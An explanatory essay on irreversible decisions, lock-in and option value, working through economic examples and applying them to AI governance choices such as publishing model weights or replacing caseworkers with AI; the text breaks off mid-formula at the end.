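# Irreversible decisions in planning for transformative technology

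## What irreversibility, lock-in and option value mean

A company that has trained an AI model can run it on its own computers and let customers send in requests. If something goes wrong, it can switch the service off within the hour, though some customers will be angry. The company can instead publish the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, for anyone to download. Once strangers hold copies, the company cannot get them all back. Both options use the same technology and may appear to offer similar benefits, but the company can correct a mistake far more easily if it has kept the weights to itself.

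An *irreversible decision* is one that people cannot undo, or can undo only at a cost that is large compared with what was at stake. Most real cases are of the second kind. The OECD handbook *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* calls a decision irreversible if it commits resources or creates costs that people cannot later recover, but adds that in practice there are "many gradations of irreversibility". If farmers clear an ancient forest and then let trees grow back, the new forest may look just like the old one, but its ecology will differ. The useful question is therefore how much of the old situation people could restore, and at what cost.

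*Lock-in* is a state that persists because leaving it has become too costly or impossible, whether or not anyone chose it. A single decision can produce it, but so can thousands of small ones. Few suburbs ever voted to make daily life impossible without a car, yet many are now in that position, and changing them would mean moving homes, shops and workplaces. (At the far extreme, lock-in could bind all later generations.)

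A *decision point* is a moment when a choice, or the failure to choose, changes which later options exist. A council that keeps delaying a decision to reserve land for a railway has passed a decision point once houses stand on the route, even if it never took a vote.

*Option value* is the extra worth of being able to choose later, with better information. A company that starts by offering its model as a service keeps some option value, because it can still publish the weights after a year of watching how people use the model. It would give up that option value if it published the weights at the start.

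### When waiting has a value

The OECD handbook explains the idea with a forest that a government can either keep or turn into farmland. The government knows fairly well what the crops would be worth but much less about the value of the forest, which might contain very valuable genetic material or very little. It can't undo clearing the land, but if it keeps the forest for now, it can decide again after biologists have studied it.

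An ordinary cost-benefit study compares clearing the forest now with keeping it for good, and recommends whichever has the higher average payoff. It leaves out the option of keeping the forest for now and clearing it later if it turns out to be worth little. Waiting can be better than both, because it lets the government avoid clearing a valuable forest or permanently keeping one worth little. This holds even if the government is not risk-averse and cares only about the average payoff.

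Waiting has this value only when it is uncertain which choice is better, a step is hard to undo, and information will arrive in time to change the choice.

If the government already knew what the forest was worth, it could decide today, and waiting would teach it nothing. Suppose instead that it could restore a cleared forest completely and at trivial cost. It should then plant crops now if they look better on average, and restore the forest if the biologists report something remarkable. Waiting would only mean lost harvests. If nobody will learn anything more about the forest, next year's government would face the same choice with the same facts.

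That last case is easy to overlook because delay often feels prudent even when nobody is learning anything. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting, and that the information has value only because the decision maker can still postpone. A finding is therefore worth nothing to this decision if it arrives after the bulldozers, or if no possible result would change the government's choice.

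Waiting is not always the better choice. The early harvests may be worth more than anything the biologists could find. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, as the OECD handbook points out for climate change. A government that delays cutting emissions avoids spending money it could never recover, but the warming that builds up in the meantime may also be irreversible. When both acting and waiting may have irreversible effects, the aim of keeping options open is not enough to decide between them.

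### From a river canyon to the theory of investment

The idea grew out of environmental economics, and one of its starting points was a dispute over a dam. By the mid-1960s, a joint venture of four private power companies and the Washington Public Power Supply System both wanted to dam the Snake River at High Mountain Sheep in Hells Canyon, near the border of Idaho and Oregon. The Federal Power Commission could license only one of them. According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), eight hydroelectric dams already stood between the site and the ocean. The Court's ruling stopped the project but, as Bailey (2017) notes, did not permanently rule out a dam there. The site could still be dammed later or left undammed, whereas a finished dam would have removed the second option.

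According to Banzhaf (2017), the economist John Krutilla testified to the Commission about the canyon after the ruling. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) then asked, in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, whether to preserve the deepest gorge in North America for wilderness recreation or develop it. They built on Krutilla's earlier conclusion that the amount of wild country worth keeping will probably grow over time, which would make irreversible changes a particularly serious problem.

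Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, added uncertainty to the analysis. They started from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated probabilities as certainties. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year, which he called the "irreversibility effect". Both found that replacing an uncertain future benefit with its average before deciding understates the case for waiting. Fisher later remarked that this shortcut may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had taken it.

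Arrow and Fisher used the term *quasi-option value* for the value of what people will learn if nobody takes the irreversible step now. They chose the name to distinguish it from an older "option value" in the same field, which depends on people disliking risk.

Economists who studied business investment reached a similar conclusion. In 1986 Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out when a firm should pay the unrecoverable cost of a project whose value keeps changing, and in 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the general theory in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. For example, a firm might consider building a factory that can make only one product, whose price will either rise or fall next year. If it builds today, it gives up the chance to see the new price first. Dixit and Pindyck counted that lost chance as part of the cost of building, so waiting can be better even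 when the project is worth more than it costs to build.

Fisher argued that the environmental and business versions of option value were formally equivalent. They share the same underlying logic, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, later showed that they measure slightly different things, which matters when putting numbers on them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

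People often learn what a new technology does only by building and using it, whereas biologists can study a forest without cutting it down. Widespread use also makes a technology hard to withdraw. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) explains Collingridge's argument that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it. Early on they can change it, but they know too little to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but in Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In his example, changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air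 pollution or the lead in petrol. Today anyone can see the harms, but change is very difficult.

Collingridge called this hardening entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the original one, so changing it means changing them too. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes a version of this in energy supply, which Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Planners forecast generous growth in demand and add supply to be safe. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more. The forecast then seems to have been right, and expanding the same system further looks safer than building smaller plants or improving efficiency. A series of decisions that each looked cautious therefore leads to lock-in.

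The dilemma affects the value of waiting. Some information arrives with time, without further use of the technology (*learning by waiting*), and some arrives only when people build or use it (*learning by doing*). Option value in the forest example depends on learning by waiting. If all the relevant information comes from doing, people learn nothing by holding off completely, and they may learn too late if they use the technology at full scale.

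Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct. He did not think better forecasting would help much, because early in a technology's development people cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone estimate their probabilities. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can soon repair. In practice this favours low fixed costs, many small units over a few huge ones, and using more than one technology at a time. He was wary of projects with long lead times (the time from decision to working system), heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He accepted that flexibility is expensive, since small units give up economies of scale.

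Croy argued that if flexibility costs money, a developer has to decide how much of it to buy, and that depends on how often things will go wrong and how badly. Collingridge had said that nobody can predict this early on. Croy thought foresight was a matter of degree, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of cars. Croy also thought that at least some, though not necessarily all, of the options under development should be correctable.

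This amendment is fair, but much of the advice still holds, because judging how hard a step would be to undo often takes less foresight than judging its consequences. A company can know that it can't recall model weights once they are published, even if it doesn't know what people will do with them.

The main later criticism is that the dilemma, stated so starkly, does not fit the record. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, a 2025 position paper, points out that Collingridge never called the dilemma insurmountable.

 

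The fullest statement of the criticism is *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that reviews roughly forty years of environmental and safety regulation. It accepts that the tension between knowledge and control is real, but finds that its severity varies widely between cases. Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways, as when a novel engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. In nuclear power and civil aviation, a few competent operators built precaution into equipment and routines before anyone fully understood the risks. Biologists who worried about early genetic engineering could pause the research because funders and a close-knit profession had power over it.

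Regulators often started late and caught up, as they did with dirty cars. The article cautions that this can count as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. This record is therefore encouraging about harms that people can clean up afterwards, but it provides much less evidence about harms they cannot.

### Why transformative technology makes this harder

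A *transformative technology* is one that can change a whole economy or society, such as electricity or advanced AI. It has wide effects and few precedents, and it may change quickly. Each of these traits weakens something planners usually rely on.

A technology's harms are harder to foresee when its effects are wide. When a technology gives people a general capability, the risks depend heavily on how they choose to use it, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts such cases among the hardest to manage. It also describes AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology as areas so loosely defined that each label covers many different activities. A rule defined by such a label can easily restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

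Collingridge hoped, as Genus and Stirling read him, that people who knew little about a technology could still avoid big mistakes by learning from similar past decisions. That works less well when there are few similar decisions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the most advanced AI will need a different kind of governance from the major technologies of the past half-century if it proves as novel as many people in the industry expect. Planners who doubt it will be that novel can rely more on past decisions.

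When a technology spreads quickly, people have less time in which they know enough to act and can still do so easily. Legal scholars call the tendency of law to fall behind technology the "pacing problem". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the term to generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed systems widely. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) predicts a similar problem for AI in robots and other machines. Earlier automation came as fixed equipment, one site at a time, whereas developers can reuse the same AI model across many industries. This suggests that AI could spread faster, but it is an inference, and the paper says only "potentially".

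Fast spread can also reverse the usual advice to wait for more information. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI to an epidemic, in which lockdowns and border closures work far better early, while the facts are still uncertain, than after the disease has spread too far to contain. The analogy may not hold for every AI risk, but where it does, acting early may also be easier to reverse than waiting, since a government can reopen a border but can't undo the spread of a disease.

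## Sorting choices by how hard they are to undo

To save their caution for the decisions that need it, planners first need to work out which ones they could reverse. A simple way to do this is to list the choices and ask what reversing each one would require, who could do it, how long it would take, and which other options would disappear in the meantime.

The managers of a public agency that decides disability benefit claims might consider buying an AI system that reads each file and drafts a decision. They could buy it for every office, try it in one, or not buy it. Their list of options should also include what will happen if nobody decides. Caseworkers may already be pasting files into public chatbots because no rule forbids it, and an old software contract may renew in March unless someone cancels it. Like the council's delay over its railway, both can close off options.

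Suppose the agency buys the system for every office and lets most of its caseworkers go. It could later cancel the contract with one letter, but rebuilding its staff would mean hiring and training new caseworkers, perhaps for two years, while claims kept coming in. The managers therefore need to ask separately how they would stop using the system and how they would restore the old service. Similarly, when governments ended the sale of leaded petrol, they could not remove the lead that people had already breathed in.

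How hard a choice is to undo also depends on who would have to agree to reverse it. The head of the agency can cancel the contract, but it may take a minister to fund new staff, and the old staff may not want to return. If a reversal needs three people's consent, any one of them can block it.

A choice is much easier to reverse when a substitute exists. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) contrasts leaded petrol and the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer with petrol cars. Governments pushed through replacements for leaded petrol and the refrigerants even though they cost more at the time, and regulation had already encouraged research to improve them. Scientists have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more than electric ones, but drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers.

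Gans finds that it can be better for governments to put more research into the leading technology than to fund a lagging one in case the leader proves harmful. The extra research can make the leader good enough to be worth using despite the harm. However, he assumes that the benefits of two successful rounds of research would outweigh the worst possible harm. Without that limit on harm, the case for having a replacement ready is stronger.

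### What makes a choice hard to reverse

The simplest obstacle is *sunk cost*, money that nobody can get back. Imagine a power station that costs $3 million a year to run, or $7 million a year if one includes the cost of building it. A newer design would cost $5 million a year, including construction. If neither existed, the new design would be the better choice. But the owner has already paid for the old station, so the comparison is now $3 million against $5 million, and the old station stays. The owner is being perfectly sensible. (People also keep old plants because they paid so much for them, even when replacing them would be cheaper, which is less sensible.)

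Some choices become more valuable as more people make them. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway benefits from using the same gauge as the lines it connects to. If it alone switched to another gauge, even a better one, its trains could no longer run on its neighbours' tracks.

People also build laws, careers and businesses around a choice. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) argues that a major technology, such as a nuclear reactor design, tends to stay in place once people adopt it, for commercial, institutional and regulatory reasons. Inspectors learn to check one kind of reactor, and suppliers make parts for it. A company that proposes another kind has to persuade people whose expertise and income depend on the first.

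Published information is hard to take back because people can copy it easily. If a hospital posts patient records online by mistake, it can take down the page within minutes, but it can't delete the files that visitors have saved. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's weights can stop hosting them but can't delete the copies that others have downloaded.

A choice can also give power to people who would resist reversing it. For example, a parliament might let a security service investigate politicians for corruption. If the service later abuses this power, the politicians who could take it away are the ones it can investigate, so few may dare to propose repealing the law. Reviewers who looked only at cost and time would still classify the decision as easy to reverse, because repeal would cost almost nothing and might take a week.

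These obstacles need different remedies, so it helps to know which one is present. With enough money, an owner can replace a power station and a government can pay every railway to change gauge together, but no amount of money will bring back the patient records.

### How users lock one another in

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how a technology whose benefits grow with use can become locked in. He published the work in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

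In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order. Each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and then keeps it. Half of them naturally lean towards A and half towards B, but both groups also value a technology more if others have already adopted it. With some simple numbers, the values are:

| | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
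|---|---|---|
| A-leaning person | 10 + number of A users | 6 + number of B users |
| B-leaning person | 6 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

At first everyone follows their own leaning. Suppose that, by chance, more B-leaning people have arrived, so that B has 11 users and A has 7. An A-leaning person would get 10 + 7 = 17 from A and 6 + 11 = 17 from B, and so has no preference. If one more person chooses B, its lead grows to 5. The next A-leaning person would get 17 from A but 18 from B, so they choose B. B-leaning people prefer B anyway. From then on everyone chooses B, and each new user makes it more attractive to the next. The same thing happens in reverse if A gets more than 4 ahead.

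Before anyone has chosen, A and B are equally likely to win. Even someone who knew everybody's tastes exactly couldn't predict the winner, because it depends on the order in which people arrive. One technology also takes over quickly, after 25 users on average if people who are indifferent follow their own leaning.

Changing course becomes much more expensive if a government waits while B's lead grows. When B is 5 ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 will win the next A-leaning person back to A. When B is 50 ahead, the subsidy has to be more than 46. Arthur warned that a government trying to keep both technologies alive at that stage would have little room for error, since a small subsidy would do nothing and a large one could drive out B instead.

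In this example neither outcome is worse overall, because half the people prefer each technology. But Arthur also showed that people can lock themselves into a worse technology when the two improve at different rates. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, A is worth 10 plus the number of existing users, and B is worth 6 plus twice the number of existing users. The first person takes A, because 10 is more than 6, and so does everyone after that. Each person chooses sensibly, but nearly everyone ends up worse off than if they had all chosen B. The hundredth person, for example, gets 109 from A but would have got 204 from B if everyone had chosen it from the start. Choosing B alone now would bring that person only 6.

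The result depends on several assumptions. If the benefit of extra users eventually levels off, both technologies may survive. If a technology becomes more expensive as it spreads, as hydropower does when the good dam sites run out, people will keep switching to whichever is behind, and neither takes over. Arthur also assumed that nobody can wait and that nobody owns either technology. In practice, the owner of a better technology could cut its price or pay for training until enough people had adopted it. But people who try to guess which technology will win may all rush to the same one, which makes lock-in more likely.

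### Keyboards and nuclear reactors

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) explains that Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys on his early typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming. By the start of the 1880s Americans owned only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival makers soon offered designs that avoided the jamming. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main rivals also began to offer QWERTY.

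David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and whose developers used the QWERTY layout. Offices wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists couldn't easily learn a new layout. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". As evidence that a better one existed, he cited wartime US Navy experiments with the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to the experiments, typists who switched would repay the cost of their retraining within ten days.

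The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disagreed in a 1990 article, which they summarised in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They eventually found a copy of the Navy report held by a Dvorak organisation in Vermont. In the experiment, 14 typists raised their speed from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on Dvorak machines, while 18 who practised on QWERTY improved by 28 percent. But the experimenters had measured the two groups differently, which hid much of the QWERTY group's progress. Liebowitz and Margolis also found testimony that Dvorak, who held the patent, had run the experiment himself.

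"The Fable of the Keys" gives more weight to a test done for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on a Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten similar typists who kept practising on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis are convincing about the Navy experiment. The later test gives a good reason not to retrain existing typists, but it involved only twenty people, and the ten who learned Dvorak already knew QWERTY, so it is much weaker evidence of which layout would have been better for beginners in 1890. QWERTY could also have won by chance even if it was as good as its rivals. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, tested claims about the keyboard's origins with probability calculations and electronic searches, and found strong support for the view that particular historical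 circumstances shaped QWERTY's success.

Other evidence suggests that people don't often get stuck with something clearly worse. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no cases of participants staying with an inferior product. However, people in a laboratory don't have years of training to lose by switching.

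Liebowitz and Margolis point out that few people have switched from QWERTY to Dvorak, even though they can reprogram a computer keyboard almost for free. They take this as a sign that Dvorak has little to offer. Gans suggests another reason in Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017). Learning a new layout may not be very hard, but people who switch will have trouble every time they use someone else's computer. Planners who estimate how hard a choice is to undo should include these continuing difficulties.

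The dispute also shows why planners shouldn't assume that a technology is locked in just because it has lasted. People may keep using it because they can't leave or because they don't see anything better. Planners can ask whether people would change if switching took no money or effort.

Nuclear power is probably a better guide to large public decisions. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water came to dominate largely because of early adoption and heavy development, despite its reputation as the inferior technology. According to Gans, heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs and were probably safer, but developers chose light water for nuclear submarines, and private companies then did the same for civilian power. Canada was the exception. NEI Magazine's *Pressuring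 light water* adds that gas-cooled reactors had once seemed likely to dominate and, like Cowan, attributes the choice largely to factors outside the technology.

It is hard to be sure that the world ended up with the worse reactor, because light water received far more development than its rivals and nobody knows how good they would have become with the same effort. Arthur made this point about steam cars, which lost to petrol cars around 1900 but might have done better if engineers had kept improving them. The reactor case does show that an early buyer with unusual needs can determine which technology everyone else uses. The choice of a reactor for submarines strongly influenced the choice for cities, even though cities have different requirements.

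### Small steps that add up

QWERTY became the national keyboard without anyone having to approve it. Offices bought typewriters, typists took lessons and schools hired teachers, and each could have chosen differently at modest cost. David calls the larger system they created "nobody's design".

The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose it introduces the AI system in its twenty offices one at a time. The first manager explains that if the system fails, the office can borrow caseworkers from the other nineteen. This is true, and head office approves. The second manager says the same, and it is still true. By the time the twentieth office applies, there are no caseworkers left to borrow. The agency has made a decision that would take years to reverse, although nearly every step looked easy to undo when head office approved it.

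A reviewer who takes the applications one by one will probably miss this. They compare each office's plan with the agency as it is at the time, and going from eleven offices to twelve changes very little. Whether the choice can be undone also depends on what the other offices have done, which isn't in the application. In Arthur's example, the purchase that takes B's lead from 4 to 5 decides the outcome but looks like every other purchase.

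Reviewers can deal with this by looking at the whole series before the first step. If they ask what it would take to bring caseworkers back to all twenty offices, they will see the problem. They might then keep three offices fully staffed, which costs money but preserves people who can train others. Treating every trial as irreversible would be worse, because the agency would never find out whether the system works.

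### Why counting options misleads

Keeping three offices staffed gives the agency only one more option, but that option may be worth more than a dozen others. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people choose between sets of options when they will pick a single option later. A larger set is at least as good as any smaller set within it, since people can ignore the extra options. It is better only if they would want one of the extras in some possible future.

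For example, suppose the agency thinks the AI system is equally likely to work well or to make serious errors, and that it will find out which within a year. Keeping the system is worth 10 if it works well and 0 if it doesn't. Going back to caseworkers is worth 6 in either case. If the agency has to keep the system, it gets 5 on average. If it can switch back, it gets 10 when the system works and 6 when it doesn't, for an average of 8.

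Now suppose the agency lays off all its caseworkers but can switch to any of five other suppliers. All six products use the same underlying AI model, so each is worth 9 if the model works well and 0 if it doesn't. The agency has six options instead of two, but its position is worth only 5, because if its current product failed, the alternatives would fail too.

The cost of using an option matters too. If hiring the caseworkers back costs 4, returning to them is worth only 2, and the average falls from 8 to 6. If rehiring costs 6 or more, the agency might as well not have the option. Two agencies with the same list of options can therefore differ greatly in flexibility. What each agency could still do for a given amount of money, and how likely it is to want to, is a better measure than the length of the list.

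Kreps later suggested that people may value flexibility because they expect surprises they can't describe in advance. This is a reason to keep some options that seem useless today, especially ones that don't depend on the same technology as everything else. But an extra option can also do harm. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's theory to people who sometimes prefer to limit their own choices. The agency's managers, for example, might want to make it impossible to switch off human checks during a busy month because they know they would be tempted to do it.

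### Eight current AI decisions

The table applies the four questions to decisions that companies and governments face now. The grades are rough judgements, and the details of a particular contract or law could change them. The cost column includes any important options that would disappear.

| Decision | Cost of reversal | Time to reverse | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the training of a model | Low: idle computers and a later launch | Hours or days | The developer |
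| Offer a model as an online service | Low: lost sales and unhappy customers | Hours | The developer, or a regulator with the legal power |
| Let an AI agent make a company's payments | Low to withdraw its access, possibly high to recover money | Minutes to withdraw access; weeks or never to recover money | The company, with its bank's help for past payments |
| Require safety tests before a model's release | Medium: companies lose what they spent on complying | Months or years | The legislature |
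| Put off such a requirement for two years | Medium at first, rising as businesses come to depend on untested models | Months or years to pass the law later | The legislature, perhaps against a stronger industry lobby |
| Build a large AI data centre | High: much of the construction money is gone, though others might rent the computers | Days to shut down; years to convert | The owner; a government could order a shutdown |
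| Replace most of a trained workforce with AI | High: the employer loses experienced people who could train others | One to three years | The employer, if it can still find people to hire |
| Publish a model's weights | No amount of money would be enough | Never, once others have copies | Nobody |

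## Putting a number on the value of waiting

A company has built a new AI system and must decide whether to deploy it this year or next. In the first year, the system would certainly earn $3 million. The result in the second year depends on how the system behaves in wide use. With probability 0.6 it works well, which is worth $20 million, and with probability 0.4 it causes serious trouble, which costs $15 million. These amounts include the benefits and harms to other people. The company can't withdraw the system after deploying it, because customers will have built it into their own products.

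By the start of the second year, outside researchers testing similar systems will know which outcome to expect. They will know this whether or not the company has deployed, so the company can learn by waiting.

| Choice | If the system works | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 3 + 20 = 23 | 3 − 15 = −12 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 20 | −15 | 6 |
| Wait, then deploy only if it will work | 20 | 0 | 12 |
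| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each average weights the two outcomes by their probabilities. For deploying now it is 0.6 × 23 − 0.4 × 12 = 9.

If the company waits for the researchers, its expected gain is 12, compared with 9 if it deploys now. It gives up the 3 it would have earned in the first year but avoids a 40 percent chance of losing 15, which is worth 6. An ordinary cost-benefit study would recommend deploying now, because it would compare the 9 only with the 0 from not deploying at all.

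The example leaves out interest, but waiting is still the better choice unless the company values a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today.

### Two measures of option value

Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with the researchers' answer and waiting without it, or 12 − 6 = 6.

Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much the company gains from being able to wait and learn, instead of having to decide now or never. If it had to decide now or never, it would deploy and get 9, so this option value is 12 − 9 = 3.

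The measures differ because the quasi-option value leaves out the first-year earnings lost by waiting. Subtracting those earnings, which are 3, from the quasi-option value of 6 gives the Dixit-Pindyck value of 3.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), an early version of Traeger's article on the subject, gives the relation for any two-period choice of this kind. Traeger adds what he calls the *simple option value*, which is the value of being able to go ahead next year without having learned anything, compared with never going ahead. In the example it is 6 − 0 = 6. The company should deploy now only if the value of doing so exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Here 9 is less than 6 + 6, so it should wait.

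By waiting, the company gains information and keeps the chance to deploy next year. The quasi-option value of 6 covers only the information, so someone who compared it with the 9 from deploying now might wrongly conclude that the company should deploy.

When deploying now is worth more than nothing, but waiting is better still, Traeger's formula for the Dixit-Pindyck value is:

Dixit-Pindyck value = quasi-option value + simple option value − value of deploying now

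In the example that is 6 + 6 − 9 = 3. If deploying now would lose money on average, the company wouldn't do it anyway, so nothing is subtracted. If deploying now is the best choice, the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, because nobody has to use an option to wait. Changing one number at a time shows how the measures behave:

| | Deploy now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Best choice |
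|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 3 | Wait |
| First year earns 7 instead of 3 | 13 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 | Deploy now |
| Failure costs 40 instead of 15 | −1 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Wait |

If deploying earns 7 in the first year, the company should deploy at once, even though the quasi-option value is still 6. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough reason to wait. If failure costs 40, the measures agree, because the company has no reason to deploy in either year without more information.

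Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares building a factory now with waiting a year to see the price of its product. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year on it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth $300 and waiting a year is worth $386, so the option to wait is worth $86. The firm should build now only if the factory costs less than $642 or, at $800, if the chance of a price rise is above 88 percent.

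Pindyck also shows that the firm can't get the same benefit by insuring itself. Building now and selling its future widgets in advance at the expected price of $100 would remove the risk, but the factory would still be worth only $300. Waiting is worth more because the firm can choose not to build if the price falls.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates both measures for a factory with all the amounts doubled. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 173 and the quasi-option value is 227. The gap is again the cost of delay, since a firm that learned nothing would get 600 by building now and 545 by building a year later. The paper concludes that the quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work. Traeger considers the Dixit-Pindyck value the more straightforward guide to a decision, but thinks the quasi-option value, together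 with the simple option value, shows more clearly what the decision maker gains and loses by waiting.

For most planners the Dixit-Pindyck value is the safer number to quote. If the company had to pay for the researchers to finish their tests, it should pay at most 3, the Dixit-Pindyck value, because without the tests it would deploy now and get 9. The quasi-option value of 6 would be too much to pay, because learning is worth that much only once the company has decided to wait. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, made the general point that the quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

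### When the information may be wrong

The example so far assumes that the researchers are always right. Suppose instead that their verdict is right 80 percent of the time, whether the system would work or fail, and imagine 100 companies in the same position. The system would work for 60 of them and fail for 40. The researchers approve 48 of the 60 good systems and, by mistake, 8 of the 40 bad ones. If every company follows the verdict, the companies gain 48 × 20 = 960 and lose 8 × 15 = 120. The net gain is 840, or 8.4 per company. Deploying now is worth 9, so the company should no longer wait.

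If the verdict is right with probability *a*, waiting and following it is worth:

0.6 × *a* × 20 − 0.4 × (1 − *a*) × 15 = 18*a* − 6

This equals 9 when *a* is 15/18, or about 83 percent. A less accurate study doesn't justify the delay, even though it would still improve next year's decision.

The formula applies only when *a* is above two-thirds. With a less accurate study, the company should deploy next year even if the verdict is bad, because the expected gain would still exceed the expected loss. Waiting is then worth 6, the same as with no study. A study that is right 60 percent of the time is better than a coin toss but worth nothing to this company, because no verdict would change its decision.

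A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the researchers make. At 80 percent accuracy, false alarms (rejecting good systems) cost each company 2.4 on average, while missed failures (approving bad ones) cost 1.2, so the company would benefit more from a study with fewer false alarms. If a failure cost 60 instead of 15, missed failures would cost 4.8 and matter more. Before agreeing to wait for a safety study, planners should ask how often it will reject something harmless and how often it will approve something dangerous.

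### When deployment can be stopped

Now return to researchers who are always right, but suppose that the company can stop the system at the start of the second year. Stopping costs *R*, which might include refunds to customers and the work of removing the system from their products, and it avoids the whole loss of 15. Deploying now is then worth:

3 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × *R* = 15 − 0.4*R*

Waiting is still worth 12, so the company should deploy now if *R*, the cost of stopping, is less than 7.5. For example, if stopping costs 5, deploying now is worth 13. This is the same 12, plus the 3 earned in the first year, minus 2 for the 40 percent chance of having to pay 5.

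If stopping costs between 7.5 and 15, the company would stop a bad system it had already deployed, but it does better to wait. If stopping costs more than 15, the company would accept the loss rather than stop, so the decision is as irreversible as in the original example.

This gives a way to value work that makes a system easier to withdraw. If stopping costs 10, deploying now is worth 11 and waiting is worth 12, so the company should wait. If its engineers could reduce the cost of stopping to 5, deploying now would be worth 13, and the company should deploy. The improvement raises the value of the company's best option from 12 to 13, so the company should pay at most 1 for it.

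The calculation assumes that the company learns about any problem before it causes damage. If the company found out only after losing the 15, being able to stop cheaply would not help. The calculation also assumes that the researchers learn as much if the company waits as they would if it deployed. If they could learn only from the system in use, waiting would be worth just 6 and the company should deploy now, unless it could find out through a small pilot.

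### How much more than its cost a project should be worth

The company in the example expects one piece of news, but the value of a mine or a power station changes all the time, and its owner can always wait a little longer. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm in this position should wait until the benefits are twice the unrecoverable cost.

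Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, explain the rule by comparing it to setting a price. A shop that raises its price earns more on each sale but makes fewer sales. Similarly, a firm that waits for a project to become more valuable gains more when it invests, but it waits longer and may never invest at all.

Suppose a project costs *I* and is now worth *V*₀, and the firm decides to invest when its value reaches *V*. In the standard model, where the project's value changes by random percentages, the expected gain is worth this much today:

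(*V* − *I*) × (*V*₀ / *V*)^*β*

The first part is the gain on the day the firm invests. The second part reduces it to allow for the wait and for the chance that the day never comes. The number *β*, which is always greater than 1, determines how quickly this reduction grows. If the project costs 100 and is now worth 100, and *β* is 2, the results are:

| Invest when the project is worth | Gain on that day | Multiply by | Value today |
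|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.44 | 22 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.11 | 22 |

The firm does best by waiting until the project is worth 200. In general, the best value at which to invest is:

*V*\* = *β* / (*β* − 1) × *I*

Pindyck calculates *β* from three numbers:

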